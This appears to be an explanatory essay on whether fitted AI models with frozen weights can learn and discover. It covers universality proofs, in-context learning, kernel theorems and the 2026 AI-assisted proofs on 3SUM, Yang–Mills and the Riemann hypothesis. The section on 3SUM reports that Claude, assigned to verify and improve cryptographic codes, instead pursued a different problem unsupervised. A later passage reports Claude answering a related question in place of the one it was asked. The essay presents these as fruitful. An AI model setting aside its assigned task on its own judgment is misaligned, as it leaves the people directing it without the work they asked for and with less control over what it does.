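Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, base their argument on changes of this kind. They argue that current AI searches well within a given set of concepts but rarely extends the set. They use the term *vocabulary gap* for the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts, and *verifier gap* for the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value will only show later.

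Their test of a useful new concept, or *primitive*, starts from the length of solutions. Let a language be a set of symbols for writing solutions, and let B be a search budget, such as the number of candidate solutions a program can try. A task's length is the length of the shortest solution that the program can find within B. If it finds none, the length is infinite. A new primitive is *generative* for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions:

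1. The length of the primitive's own definition, plus the total length of the tasks with it, is less than the total length without it.
2. Some tasks had infinite length without the primitive and have finite length with it.

Suppose that ten tasks each have a solution of 12 symbols, for a total of 120. A new symbol, or primitive, shortens each solution to 8 symbols, but its definition takes 20 because it has to cover cases that no single task needs. The total falls to 20 + 10 × 8 = 100, so the primitive meets the first condition. With only five tasks, it would save 20 symbols and its definition would add 20, so it would fail. Cao and Yang have this comparison in mind when they ask that a concept make up for its added length across many problems.

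Whether the new primitive meets the second condition depends on how many tries the program can make. Suppose the old language has ten symbols and the program tries every string in order of length. Trying all strings of up to 12 symbols takes about 1.1 trillion tries. The primitive adds an eleventh symbol, but the program now needs to search only up to length 8, which takes about 236 million tries. If the program can make ten trillion tries, the tasks were already feasible, so the primitive speeds up the search but is not generative. If it can make only a billion, the primitive makes ten previously infeasible tasks feasible. Whether a concept makes new tasks feasible therefore depends partly on how much computing the searcher has.

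The two conditions don't work well together, however. If one task in a finite family was infeasible without the primitive, its length was infinite, and so was the family's total. If the primitive makes every task feasible, the new total is finite, so the primitive meets the first condition however long its definition is. A million-symbol definition that solves the one infeasible task and helps with no others would qualify, although the first condition was meant to exclude such cases. A primitive that solves nine previously infeasible tasks but leaves a tenth infeasible fails the first condition, because both totals are infinite.

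The flaw in the formula is easy to repair and doesn't undermine the idea behind it. If each unsolved task counts as, say, 50 symbols instead of infinity, the million-symbol definition fails and the primitive that solves nine tasks can pass. Cao and Yang say that their framework is mainly conceptual and that its formal definitions need more work.

Their evidence that AI has a vocabulary gap is weaker than their definition of it. They ask whether a model that has learned no mathematics would, on seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, invent the concept of number and keep it for later use. They say that no current system does this, but they report no experiment. They also acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its own solutions into reusable functions, already extends its vocabulary in a limited way. It does so in formal languages, with tasks and a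 scoring method that people supply.

The verifier gap comes in two forms. In the first, people know what would count as success but have to wait to find out whether they have achieved it, as when a drug needs years of trials. The second is harder: the present evaluator can't score a concept at all, because the problems that would show its worth can't yet be stated. Cao and Yang give the example of entropy, whose worth became clear through later theories and technologies. The gap helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where tests and proof checkers can verify results quickly.

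People face the same difficulty, since no committee could have properly scored the concept of entropy when it was first proposed. Cao and Yang think science gets around this partly because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and some keep apparently useless ideas alive until someone finds a use for them. The argument doesn't rule out a group of fitted models doing the same, with new definitions saved in a shared library while the weights stay frozen. The gap may therefore have more to do with how people set up these systems than with fitting.

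### If brains are fitted too

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives reasons to doubt the contrast that critics of fitting usually draw, that machines fit while people understand. He argues that a single mechanism, the gradual correction of errors by gradient descent, drives most of modern AI. The source of the correct answers varies from case to case. For a language model, they come from text. For an image generator, researchers add random noise to a picture, and the correct answer is the noise they added.

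Games look harder because the result of a chess game is known only at the end. Programmers solve this by training a chess program to predict how promising a position is. Suppose it rates the current position at 0.5, meaning even chances, and the position after the next move at 0.7. Training uses 0.7 as the target for the earlier position and moves that estimate part of the way there, perhaps to 0.52. Over many games, wins and losses come to affect the estimates for the opening moves too.

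Rothschild points out that almost any problem can be trivially described as error correction. The discovery was that so many problems could be put in a form that networks learn from. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why such networks would never explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks that argument is close to collapse.

Whether people learn this way is less certain. Richard Sutton has objected that learning from labelled answers doesn't happen in nature, where animals such as squirrels learn without schooling. Rothschild largely agrees but suggests that brains may make their own labels. If a brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, then what it actually senses serves as the label. Dopamine signals in mammals also track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the chess program's updates do. This evidence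 is suggestive, and Rothschild claims only that if today's AI turns out to be a good model of human learning, then much of our learning is gradual error correction.

The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued in 2020 that brains and artificial networks are both *direct-fit* systems. Such a system fits a huge number of parameters to a dense sample of the world without first finding the simple rules behind it. It handles new cases by interpolating between the cases it was fitted to. A direct-fit model of seedlings, fitted to thousands of plants in all kinds of weather, would predict similar plants well without containing any law of growth, but it might be useless for a seedling on the Moon. Hasson and his colleagues accept much of what the critics say about fitting, but they apply it to people as well.

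Staying "between" old cases is also less clearly defined than it sounds. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Bishop quotes, wrote in 2018 that deep learning needs a dense sampling of examples. Suppose a model has been trained on 1,000 examples and is given a new one from the same source. The new example has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the range of the old ones on any one measurement. But if each example consists of 1,000 independent measurements, it has about an 86% chance of falling outside the range on at least one. Real measurements aren't independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the true figure will usually be lower. Even so, the claim that a model "only interpolates" rules out very little until someone specifies which measurements count.

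If people are fitted too, then "mere fitting" does not distinguish human from machine intelligence. But people and current AI still differ in other ways. Rothschild stresses that network design matters as well as the learning rule, and that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving objects unless researchers build in special help. Most people did not discover those laws either, despite thousands of years of watching things fall. But people keep learning while they work and choose their own experiments, and some biologists, including Johannes Jaeger, think that only organisms set their own goals. A critic can therefore drop the objection to fitting and still object that current AI has fixed weights or objectives set by people.

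### What researchers expected

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities, and was part of an AAAI report on the future of AI research.

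That is a large majority of an informed group, though people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. It is good evidence of what many researchers believed at the time, but much weaker evidence of what fitted systems can do, particularly since they answered before the mathematical results of 2026. The question also wasn't about fitting. Someone who expects the next advance to come from a different network, trained on different data for a different objective, could answer "very unlikely" and still expect general AI to be a parameterised model fitted to data. LeCun's position is close to this.

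## Mathematical results on what fixed parameters allow

Whether fixed parameters limit a system is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have answered some of it. A computer's processor keeps the same circuits from the day it leaves the factory, yet it can run both chess and payroll programs, including ones written after it was made. The circuits fetch an instruction from memory, carry it out and store the result, so what the computer does depends on what its memory contains. A language model with frozen weights can serve as the processor in such a system.

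### A frozen model as a processor

The standard mathematical description of a computer is the Turing machine. It has a strip of cells, each with a symbol in it, and a short table of rules. At each step the machine reads one cell, and the rules use that symbol and the machine's current state to determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer program can if the strip starts with a suitable description of the program.

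One of the smallest universal machines has 15 states, labelled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, if it reads 1, it leaves the 1, moves right and stays in A. If it reads 0, it leaves the 0, moves right and enters B. In state B, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters C. Starting in state A on the leftmost symbol of the strip 1 0 0, it produces 1 0 1 in three steps.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced this machine's rule table with Google's language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B. A small program around the model fetches a stored prompt containing the rules for the current state, inserts the symbol from the current cell and sends the result to the model. The model's output specifies what to write, where to move and which prompt to fetch next, and the program saves all this in memory. Only 29 cases can arise,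 and Schuurmans tested them all and found that the model handled each one correctly. The simulation is therefore exact for a run of any length, with no change to the weights.

The proof assumes that the memory is unlimited and that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. Schuurmans met the second condition by making the model always choose the most probable token. Without the extra memory, a frozen model that takes in a limited amount of text has only finitely many possible states, so it can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in formulas of arbitrary length. A laptop also has finitely many states, but few people would conclude that its behaviour is fixed. In practice, the model was brittle. Schuurmans had to avoid "if-then-else" instructions because the model did not follow them reliably, and some other models failed.

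A sceptic could also object that the surrounding program did part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the separate memory and used the text itself. The model receives two symbols from the front of the text, its output goes on the end, and the window moves along by one symbol. This requires 2,027 rules, and the researchers checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied each of them correctly. The text must be able to grow without limit, and the full list of rules accompanies every call to the model. Ordinary chatbots work slightly differently, adding new words directly after the text they have just processed. The method is also extremely slow, taking about 980,000 calls to move the simulated machine one cell to the right when the text is 100 symbols long.

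Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, with the same arrangement for reading and writing, even a 4-gram model is universal. Such a model chooses each symbol by looking up the previous three in a table. They also conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. So a universal model can still be useless, but universality does show that fixed weights don't imply a fixed set of behaviours.

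Other proofs concern transformers that theorists construct by hand. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, describe a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They assume exact arithmetic, and the number of digits their transformer needs grows slowly with the length of the computation. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the number of parameters and the number of digits in each fixed, so only the *context window*, the amount of text the model can use at once, has to grow. They show that, up to a constant factor in window length, a transformer with a window of a given length can compute exactly what a Turing machine can with that many memory cells.

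Their method needs roughly as many generated tokens for each simulated step as the machine has cells. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a method that needs fewer. Ignoring constant factors, simulating a machine with a million cells would take about 1,000 tokens per step instead of a million, and running the same layers 100 times before each token would reduce this to about 10.

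All these proofs establish that a suitable input exists. Someone still has to find that input before the frozen model can run the program it contains.

### Learning within the input

An input can also contain examples of an unfamiliar task. After a few of them, a chatbot can often do the next one correctly, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the hidden states change, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from its input.

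A very small model shows how this can happen. A transformer's attention layers compare the current item with earlier items and add up information from them, giving more weight to better matches. In a simplified version called linear attention, the weight comes from multiplying the items together. Suppose the examples are pairs of numbers (x, y) and training has left the layer with one fixed number, 0.2. For a new x, it computes

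prediction = 0.2 × (sum of y·x over the examples) × new x

If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2 + 8 = 10, and the prediction is 2 times the new x, or 6 for x = 3. If the examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2), the sum is −1 − 4 = −5, and the prediction is −1 times the new x, or −3 for x = 3. The layer has learned two different rules from the examples, with the same 0.2 in both cases.

Gradient descent would have found the same rules. If the line y = wx starts with w = 0, it predicts 0 everywhere, so one step on both examples together with a learning rate of 0.2 raises w by 0.2 × (sum of y·x). Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved this equivalence for any number of inputs and outputs in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and showed that a stack of such layers can take one step per layer.

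The fixed number limits what the layer can learn. The value 0.2 works here because 1² + 2² = 5, and 1/5 is 0.2. With a third example, (3, 6), which follows the same rule as the first two, the sum becomes 28 and the layer predicts 5.6 times the new x instead of 2 times. A smaller number and more layers would fix this. With 0.05, three layers in a row arrive at 1.4, 1.82 and 1.95 times the new x. But no value and no number of layers of this kind will produce a curve. Given (1, 1) and (2, 4), the original layer predicts 5.4 for x = 3, where squaring would give 9. The frozen weights determine which rules the layer can learn, just as the choice of a straight line did for the seedling.

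Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small models on many random problems of this sort, to see whether training would produce the same solution. After a correction for scale, the weights of a trained single-layer model matched those they had worked out by hand. On inputs larger than any in training, the model lost accuracy in the same way as gradient descent. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched an improved version of it. Models with ordinary network layers before the attention layer could also learn sine waves from examples.

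It is doubtful how far this applies to commercial language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the hand-made solution needs some tables of weights to be more than 99.99% zeros, unlike those in real models. It also contains a number that would have to change with the number of examples. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, and found that the two changed its outputs differently. For instance, the order of the examples affects a language model's output, whereas gradient descent that sums over all the examples gives the same result in any order. This is good evidence that language models don't simply run gradient descent on their prompts, though they could still learn from them in some other way.

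A newer line of work describes the effect of a prompt as a change of weights that never actually takes place. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 3. Without the prompt its input would be 2, and with the prompt it is 5, so its output is 15. Someone could get the same output without the prompt by raising the weight from 3 to 7.5. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that an equivalent change exists for whole tables of weights:

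ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here W is the table, a is the layer's input without the prompt, and δ is what the prompt adds to it. In the small example, a is 2 and δ is 3, so the change is 4.5. The update has the same form as a LoRA update whose thin tables are a single column and a single row. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to current designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. With the computed changes and no prompt, the model produced almost exactly the same probabilities as it did with the prompt.

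This result is limited because the equivalent weight change differs from token to token. If the prompt takes another token's input from 4 to 5, the change is 0.75 instead of 4.5, so no single new weight can replace the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues recompute the changes for every token, which requires first running the model with the prompt. Dherin and colleagues also say that writing the changes as gradient descent is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of additions can take that form. They found that a single averaged change could approximate a prompt's effect, but only in a one-layer model of linear problems.

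One network's weights can be part of another network's input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) shows that a transformer with fixed weights can run a program that carries out the full training procedure for a small two-layer network. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a fixed transformer that imitates a "virtual" network whose weights are written in the prompt. The transformer's parameters are fixed in such a system, but those of the network it imitates are not, so whether "the parameters" change depends on which network is meant.

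A chatbot's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, but it can still learn from examples in its input. It loses what it has learned this way once the examples leave the input.

### Models that grow with their data

In statistics, the designer of a *parametric* model fixes the number of parameters before seeing the data. In a non-parametric model, such as the one that returned the seedling's nearest stored measurement, the number can grow with the data. This *nearest-neighbour* model consists of three measurements after three weeks and 52 after a year. It isn't limited to a line or a parabola, and with enough measurements it can follow almost any growth curve.

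This method is still data-fitting, because every prediction comes from matching a new case to old data. If the last measurement was 9 centimetres in week 4, it predicts 9 for week 10 and for week 100. The refitted line at least predicts 22 for week 10. People also usually choose some of the method's settings, such as how many neighbours to use, by seeing what predicts best on data they have set aside, which is fitting in the ordinary sense. Before the gardener has measured week 4, for example, the average of the nearest two measurements is 4 centimetres.

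The gardener must also choose how to measure distance. Suppose the gardener wants to predict the height of a plant that is 4 weeks old and growing at 20 degrees. The records contain one plant of the same age at 26 degrees and another that is 8 weeks old at 20 degrees. If the gardener adds the differences in weeks and degrees, the older plant is nearer, at a distance of 4 against 6. If the gardener counts age in days instead, the older plant is 28 away and the other, still 6 away, is nearer. So although the model grows by itself, its predictions depend on a scale that the gardener chose.

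### Trained networks as sums over their examples

A *kernel machine* is a more refined relative of nearest-neighbour prediction. It compares a new input x with stored examples x₁, x₂ and so on, and adds up their influence:

y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the coefficients a and the constant b. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a theorem that critics of deep learning can use. It states that a model trained by gradient descent, whatever its design, ends up as approximately a sum of this kind over its training examples. The similarity measure is the *path kernel*:

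K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

∇y(x) lists, for each weight, how fast the output for x rises as that weight increases. The product of two such lists is large if the same weight changes move both outputs in the same direction. The integral adds up these products over all of training.

The seedling's line, y = wx + b, shows why the theorem holds. The output rises by x for each unit of w and by 1 for each unit of b, so the product for weeks x and x′ is x·x′ + 1. For week 4 with itself this is 17, and for weeks 3 and 4 it is 13. When the gardener took one step on the new measurement, the miss was 2.67 and the learning rate was 0.01. The prediction for week 4 therefore rose by 0.01 × 2.67 × 17 = 0.45, from 6.33 to 6.79, and the prediction for week 3 rose by 0.01 × 2.67 × 13 = 0.35. At every step, each training example moves each prediction in proportion to the example's miss and its similarity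 to the input being predicted, as measured by the product. Adding these movements to the untrained model's prediction gives the trained model's prediction.

The similarities never change for a line, but in a neural network they change as the weights do, so the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps. Domingos thought it probably also held for more elaborate versions of gradient descent, but did not prove this. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the theorem to learning rates that vary during training.

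Domingos concluded that a network's weights are in effect its training examples laid on top of one another. He thought this cast doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations, and helped explain why networks can fail suddenly on inputs unlike their training examples. If he is right, Cao and Yang's complaint about fixed concepts has a mathematical basis.

But the coefficients in Domingos's formula depend on the input, as he acknowledges. In an ordinary kernel machine, a₁ has the same value for every x once training is done. In his version, a₁ is an average over training that gives more weight to the moments when x and x₁ were similar, so it is different for each x. If coefficients could vary freely with the input, almost any function would count as a kernel machine. With a single example, setting a₁ to f(x)/K(x, x₁) would reproduce any function f wherever K isn't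 zero. Domingos's coefficients don't vary freely, so his theorem does have content, but the restriction he proved is looser than the name "kernel machine" suggests.

The path kernel can also count inputs as similar even when they are far apart, as Domingos notes of the peaks of a sine wave. Training shapes the kernel, so any representation the network has learned affects which inputs the kernel treats as similar. The theorem also allows a model to pick up something new in use. It would apply to the small attention layer too if gradient descent had produced its 0.2. The x in the theorem would then be the whole input, including the examples, and the layer could still pick up the rule −x from a prompt even if no prompt in training had followed that rule.

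### Finite storage and a large world

A more basic limit comes from counting. A model whose weights take up n bits can have at most 2ⁿ different settings. With 10 bits there are 1,024 settings, but 11 unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible sets of answers, so no 10-bit model can store every set. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights takes 16 bits, its weights take up 2.8 trillion bits, which is still finite. Qiu and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their transformer can't have memorised every computable function, since there are infinitely many.

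The limit is strict only for facts that have no pattern. For example, a short program can multiply any two numbers without storing a multiplication table. The limit also applies to a model that updates its weights. Such a model still has only n bits, so once they are full it can store new unrelated facts only by losing old ones. The counting argument therefore supports adding memory, but does not by itself support changing weights.

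Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, the founders of Oak Lab, offer the *big world hypothesis* as a reason to keep changing an agent's parameters. In many problems, they argue, the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent can't store the right response to everything and does better to keep adapting to the part of the world it is currently in.

For example, suppose a quantity is 2 for a hundred days, then −1 for a hundred days, and so on forever, and an agent can store only one number. If its prediction must stay fixed, the best choice is the average, 0.5, which gives a squared error of 2.25 every day. If it replaces its number each day with the latest value, it is wrong only on the days when the quantity switches. The squared error on those days is 9, or 0.09 per day on average. The cycle itself never changes, and the agent has to keep changing its number only because it is too small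 to store the cycle. An agent with room for both values and a count of the days could predict perfectly with a fixed rule.

This suggests that the need to adapt might disappear as models get larger. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue that it would remain. They describe an agent that is part of the world, and so is limited relative to it however much capacity the agent has. Whether this limit matters in practice depends on the task. A model may be large enough to translate nearly all the French it is given, yet may not be large enough for ten years of work as one company's assistant.

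Where the hypothesis holds, something in the system must keep changing, but it could be a memory next to the model instead of the *weights*. The agent in the example could follow the fixed rule "predict yesterday's value" and keep yesterday's value in its input, as a chatbot keeps a saved note. One number is enough memory for a single cycle, but with thousands of overlapping cycles the memory would fill up too, and the system would need a good way to decide what to keep.

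## New mathematics from fitted models

Critics of data-fitting predict that in practice a fitted model will recombine what people gave it and never find anything they didn't know. Mathematics is a good test of this prediction because a proof checker can confirm that a result is right, and specialists usually know whether it is new. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted two long-standing assumptions about computing speed, showed that an important physical theory is mathematically well defined, and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

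### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do in the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, or a trillion steps for a million numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map, and textbook methods take about n³ steps for n places. After decades of work, researchers had sped these methods up only slightly, and many assumed that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3. Because of this assumption, if a faster method for another problem would also give a faster method for 3SUM, they took that as evidence that the other problem was hard.

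*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The algorithm currently has no practical use, because its constant factors are enormous and n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n² for a million numbers. Even ignoring the constant factors, a list would need more than 10^376 numbers for the algorithm to halve the work. But the two hypotheses ruled out any lower exponent, so a tiny reduction is enough to refute them.

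The algorithm computes selected entries in a large table. Suppose two towns have N readers each, and the table shows, for every pair of readers from different towns, how many of 100 books both have read. We want a tenth of the entries. Checking every book for every wanted pair takes 10N² steps. Fast matrix multiplication instead computes the whole table in slightly more than N² steps, by repeatedly splitting the job into smaller ones. The new algorithm starts the same way but skips every smaller job that no wanted pair needs. This reduces the total to about 0.75N², again ignoring constant factors, provided that N is extremely large. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, in order to argue that the table problem was hard. Combined with the new algorithm, the same conversions give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths.

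Anthropic's model Claude produced the core algorithm. An employee had set an internal research model to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography, one of which concerned codes whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Claude was assigned to verify and improve the codes, but instead developed an algorithm that solves the related problem faster. The session produced 16 million output tokens, roughly the length of 200 novels, with no human input.

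Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified it, removed its dependence on random choices and replaced some of its steps with published results that Claude had reinvented. They also extended the algorithm to answer questions about pairs that nobody had listed in advance. After they finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to write the paper's main results in Lean, a language for formal proofs, so that a computer could check them.

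The ingredients were old. The fast multiplication method dates from 1982 and uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams had suggested the plan to students years earlier, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, had written up their unsuccessful attempts by March 2023.

She later tested how much those notes helped by giving them to two public versions of Claude, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, along with the 1982 paper and a paper of related conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. With a second prompt, each found the table algorithm needed for 3SUM and shortest paths, after about 31 and 45 minutes. When she withheld the notes and asked only for the first step, neither model managed it in three attempts.

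Vassilevska Williams concluded that she and Akmal had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result, and that Claude could find it only because of the field's earlier work. The experiment supports the first conclusion well, though each model had only three attempts. It also suggests that the plan was the hard part. But the notes were unpublished, so the internal model presumably arrived at the plan without them. Even if it did so by recombining earlier work, it completed a result that two specialists who already had the plan failed to complete.

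### Yang–Mills theory

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, usually by approximation, for instance by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. But nobody had proved that an exact theory in four dimensions exists for these calculations to approximate. The proof that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026 establishes that one exists in the "pure" case, which leaves out matter such as quarks. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

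A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In the committee's report, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The theorem is still new, but inadequate credit makes it harder to tell which ideas came from the model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. For s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, the real part of s is 1/2 wherever the extended function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases. The zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies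 that the formula's error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a larger family of functions. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

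Alpöge contributed far more than the employee who set Claude to work on cryptography. By his account, he had an idea of how to combine two arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond what he could follow in detail.

The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 2)⁵ has a zero repeated five times at 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has five at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows a natural way to differentiate whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of operations called theta lifts, which come from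 the study of highly symmetric functions. Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge singled this out as the step that would most astonish other mathematicians.

A formal proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing if the theorem is stated incorrectly. To avoid this, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

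Rubinstein ran a separate check and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The shorter version passed the same kinds of check.

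### Frozen or trained on the problem

You can't tell from a finished Lean file whether the model that wrote it had frozen weights or spent a week training on the problem. The published account of the 3SUM result describes one long session and mentions no training on the problem, but doesn't explicitly rule it out. Vassilevska Williams's experiment is more informative because she used public models, which are normally frozen, and supplied everything as text. Frozen weights were therefore enough to get from the plan to the theorem, even if Anthropic didn't use them to find the plan.

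Less information is available about the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge describes weeks of work with Claude. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) can't say how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in directing AI and how much reflects better models and more computing. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained its model, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on that.

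Google DeepMind did disclose a change of weights in an earlier system, AlphaProof. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean and learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward based on whether Lean's checker accepts the proof. For the hardest problems it uses a form of test-time training, in which it generates millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, tries to prove them, and adjusts its weights according to the results before returning to the original. If the task is to prove something about every whole number, one variant might cover only even numbers. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after up to three days of computing.

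AlphaProof's parameters therefore changed while it worked on the problems, but its objective, a proof that Lean accepts, stayed the same. The Olympiad problems already had solutions, so this is more an example of learning during a task than of discovery.

### The missing failures

Companies announce proofs but seldom failed attempts. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, according to an account in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Its success rate depends on how many problems it tried, and would be about 94% if it tried 400 but about 1% if it tried 40,000.

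Selection can also make AI look more capable than it is by favouring problems that suit it. A famous problem may have stayed open because it needs patience or an unusual combination of specialities, which a model can supply more easily than a person. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks this suspicion was reasonable for earlier successes but not for this one, because people had already been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the test for decades. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Naming the problem in advance is a good answer to the charge that someone picked the target afterwards, but one success doesn't establish a success rate.

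An earlier failure on the same problem did become public. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude instead produced a new result on a related question. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution, and three months later Alpöge released the proof. If the first attempt had produced nothing, outsiders might never have heard of it, which is why the published failures of Fable and Opus without Akmal's notes are valuable.

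The prediction that fitted models can't find anything new is still wrong, because one genuine discovery refutes it, however many failures there were. The unreported failures matter for judging how often such systems succeed, and on what kinds of problem.

### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

A critic can still make the narrower claim that the models found new theorems by rearranging old ideas. This is true of every proof in the sense that it is derived from axioms, and Rubinstein's check traces even the Riemann proof back to three. The claim is informative about AI in particular only if it means that a specialist could recognise all the important ideas as existing ones.

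The 3SUM refutation nearly fits that description. Its main new idea is to discard the unnecessary parts of a method from 1982, and experts had tried the same thing on other methods. Much good human mathematics is also like this.

Opinion on the Riemann proof is less settled. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like recombination on a huge scale. But other mathematicians in the same round-up were discussing what its new ideas might lead to, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling them would take years. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models. The 22 November version reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, leaving those steps to the Lean code. Until people can follow the argument,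 they can't be very confident about which of its ideas are new.

Persiflage thinks that proof and understanding used to arrive together but are now separate. He borrows an analogy from the mathematician Daniel Litt: Alpöge has taken a book containing a proof off the shelf of an endless library, and "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read it. When a reader objected that the analogy left out Alpöge's agency, Persiflage agreed and added that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. Brian Conrad, another number theorist, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Neither Conrad nor Persiflage disputed that the proof is correct.

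Even when a proof is readable, it may be unclear where its ideas came from. Vassilevska Williams points out that a language model can pass on other researchers' ideas without attribution, so that neither its user nor the reader knows whose they were. A concept that looks new in a proof may come from an obscure paper. The chain of √X theta lifts is perhaps the best candidate for a new idea. Alpöge credits Claude with the chain's length, but the two had jointly thought of chaining lifts.

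The vocabulary gap, AI's supposed difficulty in inventing concepts worth keeping, therefore remains an open question here. The verifier gap hardly mattered, because people had stated the conjectures precisely and Lean could check the proofs. But Lean can't check whether a definition is fruitful, and it accepted both the 17-million-line proof and the short one.

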